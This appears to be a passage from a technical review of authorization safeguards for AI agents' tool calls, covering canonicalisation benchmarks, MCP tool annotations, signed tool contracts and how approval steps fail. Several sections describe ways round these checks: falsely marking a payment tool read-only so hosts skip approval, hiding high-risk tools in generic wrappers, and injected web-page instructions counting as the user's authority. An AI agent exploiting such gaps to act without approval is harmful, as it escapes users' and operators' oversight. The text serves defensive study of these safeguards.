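Approvals, prohibitions and execution budgets depend on someone writing correct rules for each tool. Xu and colleagues measured how often such rules fail on 648 pairs of calls to 27 high-risk tools. In half of the pairs, the two calls had the same effect and should have received the same canonical form, while in the other half the effects differed and the forms should have too. The researchers reserved these pairs for the final test, which makes it harder to fit the rules to them.

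With tool-specific forms, the canonicaliser failed to match 0.9% of equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%. It matched none of the pairs with different effects. The only whole numbers that fit the two percentages are 3 and 45 out of 324.

That is a large improvement, but 279 of the 324 equivalent pairs matched even without tool-specific forms, probably because the calls differed only in ways that a general encoder removes, such as field order. If the tool-specific rules broke none of these matches, they resolved 42 of the other 45 pairs. A company whose agents often swap a supplier's name for its account number would have more pairs that need such rules than this benchmark does, and its error rates could be higher with or without them.

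### What zero errors in 324 pairs can establish

A test can find no false matches even if the canonicaliser sometimes makes them. Suppose a share p of all effect-distinct pairs produces a false match, and the 324 pairs are an independent random sample. The chance of finding none is (1 − p)³²⁴. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)³²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/324) ≈ 0.9%.**

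If the true rate of false matches were above 0.9%, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one. For missed matches, with three in 324, the same method gives an upper bound of about 2.4%.

Finding no cases in a sample can be weak evidence that none exist, as Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) illustrates. Among 194 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the study found none that had annotated only some of their tools, which puts an upper bound of 1.53% on the share of such servers. An earlier run had found four among 214, or 1.9%. Afsar reports the disagreement but does not explain it.

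Xu and colleagues' pairs are weaker evidence than the formula implies, because they are not independent. They come from 27 tools, with an average of 12 effect-distinct pairs per tool, and each tool's pairs all pass through the same rules. If the rule for currencies is right, it will probably be right in every pair that tests it. In the extreme case, a tool's pairs would all succeed or all fail together, so the test would contain only 27 independent observations and the upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/27), or about 10.5%. The appropriate bound lies between 0.9% and 10.5%, and finding it would require knowing how strongly errors cluster by tool.

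Even the higher figure is calculated as if the tools and pairs were a random sample. But researchers built the benchmark, and they have to think of a difference before they can write a pair that tests it. Someone who forgets to include the debited account in the canonical form for payments is unlikely to write two calls that differ only in that account, so the benchmark would probably miss the error.

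An attacker doesn't choose calls at random either. If one in 10,000 pairs of calls with different effects produced a false match, a random test of 324 such pairs would find no false matches about 97% of the time, but an attacker who found such a match could use it every time.

### Does a missed match escape the budget?

In Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, a missed match usually leads to a refusal, although the name "evasion" suggests that the second call bypasses the execution budget. Before issuing an authorization, CapLease recomputes the action's identity from its complete arguments and checks that the user's confirmation covers that identity.

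A retry that the canonicaliser fails to recognise therefore needs a new confirmation, and the supplier is paid twice only if the user, or software acting automatically, confirms it. *Faramesh* has no such check, so an unrecognised retry leads to a second payment if the policy permits it.

For CapLease, the fall from 13.9% to 0.9% mainly means fewer refusals. In the experiment on uncertain outcomes, agents repeated an equivalent call 4,036 times. If those repeats had varied like the benchmark pairs, the weaker method would have failed to recognise about 560 of them and the tool-specific forms about 37. There is no evidence that they did, so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

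### 720 broken normalisers

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* uses a different kind of test, in which engineers break something on purpose and see whether the program notices. Zhu and Wang planted 12 faults in the normaliser for each of their system's 60 routes:

| Fault | Per route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Omit one of the canonical effect's ten fields | 10 | 600 |
| Name the wrong handler, command, endpoint, script or tool | 1 | 60 |
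| Use the wrong kind of action | 1 | 60 |

The system rejected all 720 before anything reached a sink. This is good evidence that a normaliser that omits the recipient cannot get an action approved. However, a program can detect all of these faults by checking whether a field is present or a name is the expected one.

Wrong values are harder to detect. The normalisers receive fields that another program has already separated, and they don't fully check the types of nested values. A normaliser that turned ¥500 into ¥50,000, or looked up the wrong account for a supplier, would still supply all ten fields. So would one that joined a command's arguments with spaces, as CATP's adapter does.

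The test also doesn't compare the declared effects with those of a real system. Suppose a company's support software emails the customer whenever somebody closes a ticket. If the person who wrote the profile didn't know this, the declared effect of closing a ticket would leave out the email. All 720 faults would still cause a rejection, because the test compares each normaliser with the profile and never runs the support software. In the experiments, the sinks belonged to a simulated world that behaved as the profile declared.

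Zhu and Wang also planted 24 faults in the profile's structure, for example by removing a route or adding a path around the security check. The system rejected all of these too, but it can detect a path only if somebody has entered it in the profile. Zhu and Wang assume that the profile matches the deployed system. To test this, a company would have to run each operation on a test copy of its real software and compare every resulting change with the declared one.

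### Correct rules with false inputs

Even a correct canonicaliser relies on information from elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' design, a check before CapLease decides whether an action may go ahead. That check uses the tool's schema, the organisation's policy, and provenance records, which show whether a piece of information came from the user or from an outside source such as a web page. The researchers ran 9,584 security cases with honest inputs, then introduced one kind of error at a time:

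| Condition | Unsafe executions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Honest schemas and provenance | 0 | 0% |
| Tools with side effects marked read-only | 9,302 | 97.1% |
| External evidence treated as the user's authority | 9,020 | 94.1% |
| Organisation's policy omitted | 141 | 1.5% |

The read-only label does so much damage because it makes a payment look like a search, which needs no approval. Promoting external evidence has a similar result, since an instruction hidden in a web page then counts as the user's own. Omitting the policy mattered less, probably because the other checks stopped most of the same cases. It would matter more with a larger share of cases that only the policy could stop, such as a payment to a supplier the company has blocked.

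These percentages measure what happens once an input is wrong, not how often schema authors make such mistakes. One mislabelled tool would not expose all the others.

#### Signed and unsigned contracts

Somebody could also change a correct label before it reaches the program that relies on it. Xu and colleagues tested this with 74 tool schemas from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. They classed 27 of the tools as high-risk and 47 as benign, and made six versions of each schema. Some versions omitted the description or gave the tool a neutral name. Others added misleading text about being read-only, downgraded the risk annotation, or hid the tool inside a generic wrapper, such as a tool called `execute` that takes `transfer_funds` as an argument. Applying five classification methods to every version produced 74 × 6 × 5 = 2,220 results.

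Two programs, one that judged tools by name and one that judged them by schema text, each accepted all 27 high-risk tools when they were inside wrappers. A program that read unsigned metadata accepted all 27 when their annotations were downgraded. With *authenticated contracts*, tool descriptions that only a trusted publisher can issue, the program rejected all 27 high-risk tools in both cases and still accepted all 47 benign tools inside wrappers.

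Authentication therefore stopped the tampering without blocking harmless tools. But the researchers had fixed the correct classification of each tool beforehand, so the test didn't cover contracts that were already wrong when the publisher signed them. Such contracts can lead to unsafe executions, as the 9,302 cases show.

### What MCP's tool annotations provide

Most agents connect to tools that come without a contract of this kind. MCP instead lets the server that offers a tool attach four optional hints, with cautious defaults:

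| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, not only add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true |

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification requires host programs to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, but it doesn't provide a way to sign them. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), each client decides how much weight to give these hints, and most clients trust a server if the user has installed it. The post warns that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files. It distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce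 one, and recommends relying on controls such as sandboxes for guarantees.

Even accurate hints provide little of the information needed to define canonical forms. `idempotentHint` covers calls with the same arguments, but no hint establishes whether `"500"` and `"500.00"` are the same amount, or which fields the tool ignores. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined the annotations of 98,291 tools on remote servers. Many tools had annotations, but the vocabulary could not fully express any of the capabilities that the researchers consider necessary for safe effects. These capabilities include recognising two attempts at the same operation and finding out whether an earlier attempt succeeded.

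Afsar found annotations less common. Of 2,766 tools, 58.8% had none, and 122 of the 194 servers annotated nothing. The difference may come from the samples, since Afsar studied packages that run on the user's own machine. None of the tools had a fatal error in its schema, so developers can evidently write well-formed schemas. But a well-formed schema can still omit an effect, such as a payment tool emailing a receipt to a third party.

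In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 41 open-source host programs and agent libraries, using the default settings. For the 25 applications among the hosts, 60.7% of the pairings had no enforced human approval. That figure would fall to 5.4% if every host asked the user unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairings involve tools that the researchers class as destructive but whose annotations make them look safe.

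Some of those annotations may be honest. Yao and colleagues count sending messages and moving money as destructive, but MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. A payment tool adds a transaction without deleting anything, so its developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, even though a company would want to approve every payment.

A few hosts already act on the labels. The coding agent Codex CLI skips its approval prompt for tools marked both read-only and non-destructive, and the code editor VS Code skips it for tools marked read-only. Falsely labelling a payment tool in this way would therefore remove the approval step in either program, much as in Xu and colleagues' test. Ignoring every safe label would avoid this but add prompts. Even under the rule that leaves 5.4% unapproved, applications would prompt for approval in 82.6% of the combinations in which a tool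 looked risky but was harmless, up from the current 32.5%.

### Vendor, host or gateway

Three parties could write a tool's canonical form: the tool's vendor, the developer of the host program, or the operator of an independent gateway between the host program and the tool.

| Author | Knows best | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor | What the code does with each argument | Leaves out a side effect or understates a risk |
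| Host developer | The user, the session and the default accounts | Guesses the tool's defaults |
| Gateway operator | How different hosts express the same action | Relies on incomplete or outdated documentation |

The vendor is best placed to know whether a missing currency means dollars and whether the tool trims spaces from a password. But vendors don't always describe their tools accurately. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and judged 9.93% inconsistent. In their example, a tool described as only looking up the weather also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and sends an analytics event. A canonical form based on that description would include the city but none of the three side effects.

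The 9.93% isn't an estimate of how many vendors would write unsafe forms. Most of the inconsistencies concerned a tool's main function, and the most common type was a description that promised more than the code delivered. An approval for such a tool covers something that doesn't happen, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous. Language models also made the judgments, so some will be wrong. Still, Shi and colleagues attribute many unintentional mismatches to causes such as outdated documentation. A canonical form could go out of date in the same way, and a dishonest vendor could deliberately leave a field out of it.

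The host's developer is better placed to fill in who the user is and which account the user normally pays from. But one host may connect to hundreds of tools whose code its developer has never seen. Trofimov and Novikov point out that software that controls its own adapters can record the properties it needs for each tool, but a shared interface doesn't carry these records over to other software. Every host's developer would therefore have to repeat the work.

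Zhou found that canonical forms can also fail to carry over between hosts because hosts encode the same action differently. Claude Code's call to write a file has a separate field for the path, so a rule can block any write to a folder called `secrets`. Codex sends a patch as a single piece of text with no path field, and the same rule doesn't block it. In tests with the actual programs, Codex also used the tool name `Bash` for both shell commands and file edits. A company that uses both agents would need an adapter for each, and a test that both adapters produce the same form for the same edit.

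If vendors and hosts divide the work informally, each may assume that the other decides which fields matter, and neither may notice a missing field. One server's developers made a similar assumption about confirmation, which they disabled by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yet Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, while 32 of the 41 hosts and libraries have no approval step by default.

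An independent gateway can apply one set of rules to every host. Its operator has no stake in making a tool look harmless and can refuse tools that nobody has reviewed. However, the operator knows the vendor's code only through documentation and testing, and knows the user's default account only if the host supplies it. A mistake in the canonical form for a popular payment service would affect all the gateway's customers at once, though a correction would reach them just as quickly.

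A sensible arrangement would divide the work according to what each party knows. The vendor would draft the form and provide a test account. The gateway's operator would run pairs of calls there, compare the results, and sign the form only if the differences the form ignores have no effect. The operator would be responsible for the final form, because a signature from a party that hadn't tested the tool would protect only against tampering. The host would supply the user and the account from its trusted settings.

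### When the tool changes

A form that was correct when somebody signed it can become wrong after an update. Zhu and Wang require a new version of the profile whenever a tool, a command, a normaliser or a sink changes. The new version invalidates any outstanding tickets, so the agent has to prepare those actions again. This works only if the profile's maintainer learns of the change.

An MCP server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed hosts when its list of tools changes. The fields listed for a tool's definition include a name, descriptions and schemas, but no version number. A host can instead hash the whole definition and, if the hash changes, stop using the canonical form until somebody has reviewed it.

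Such reviews might be fairly rare. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry for 88.6 days and found that 3.3% changed their descriptions within 30 days. According to Afsar's summary, the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, so an operator could expect most of the work to come from a few vendors. But the study measured published descriptions, not how the tools behaved, and a vendor can change a tool's code without updating its description.

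For a package on the user's own machine, the host can keep using the reviewed version. It usually can't do this for a remote server, where the vendor controls which code runs. Afsar found that remote-only servers grew from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026. If a remote payment service changed its default currency from US to Canadian dollars without changing its definition, the digest of the definition would stay the same and the host would have no reason to ask for a review. Either the vendor would have to announce the change or the gateway's operator would have to discover it by regularly repeating the test payments.
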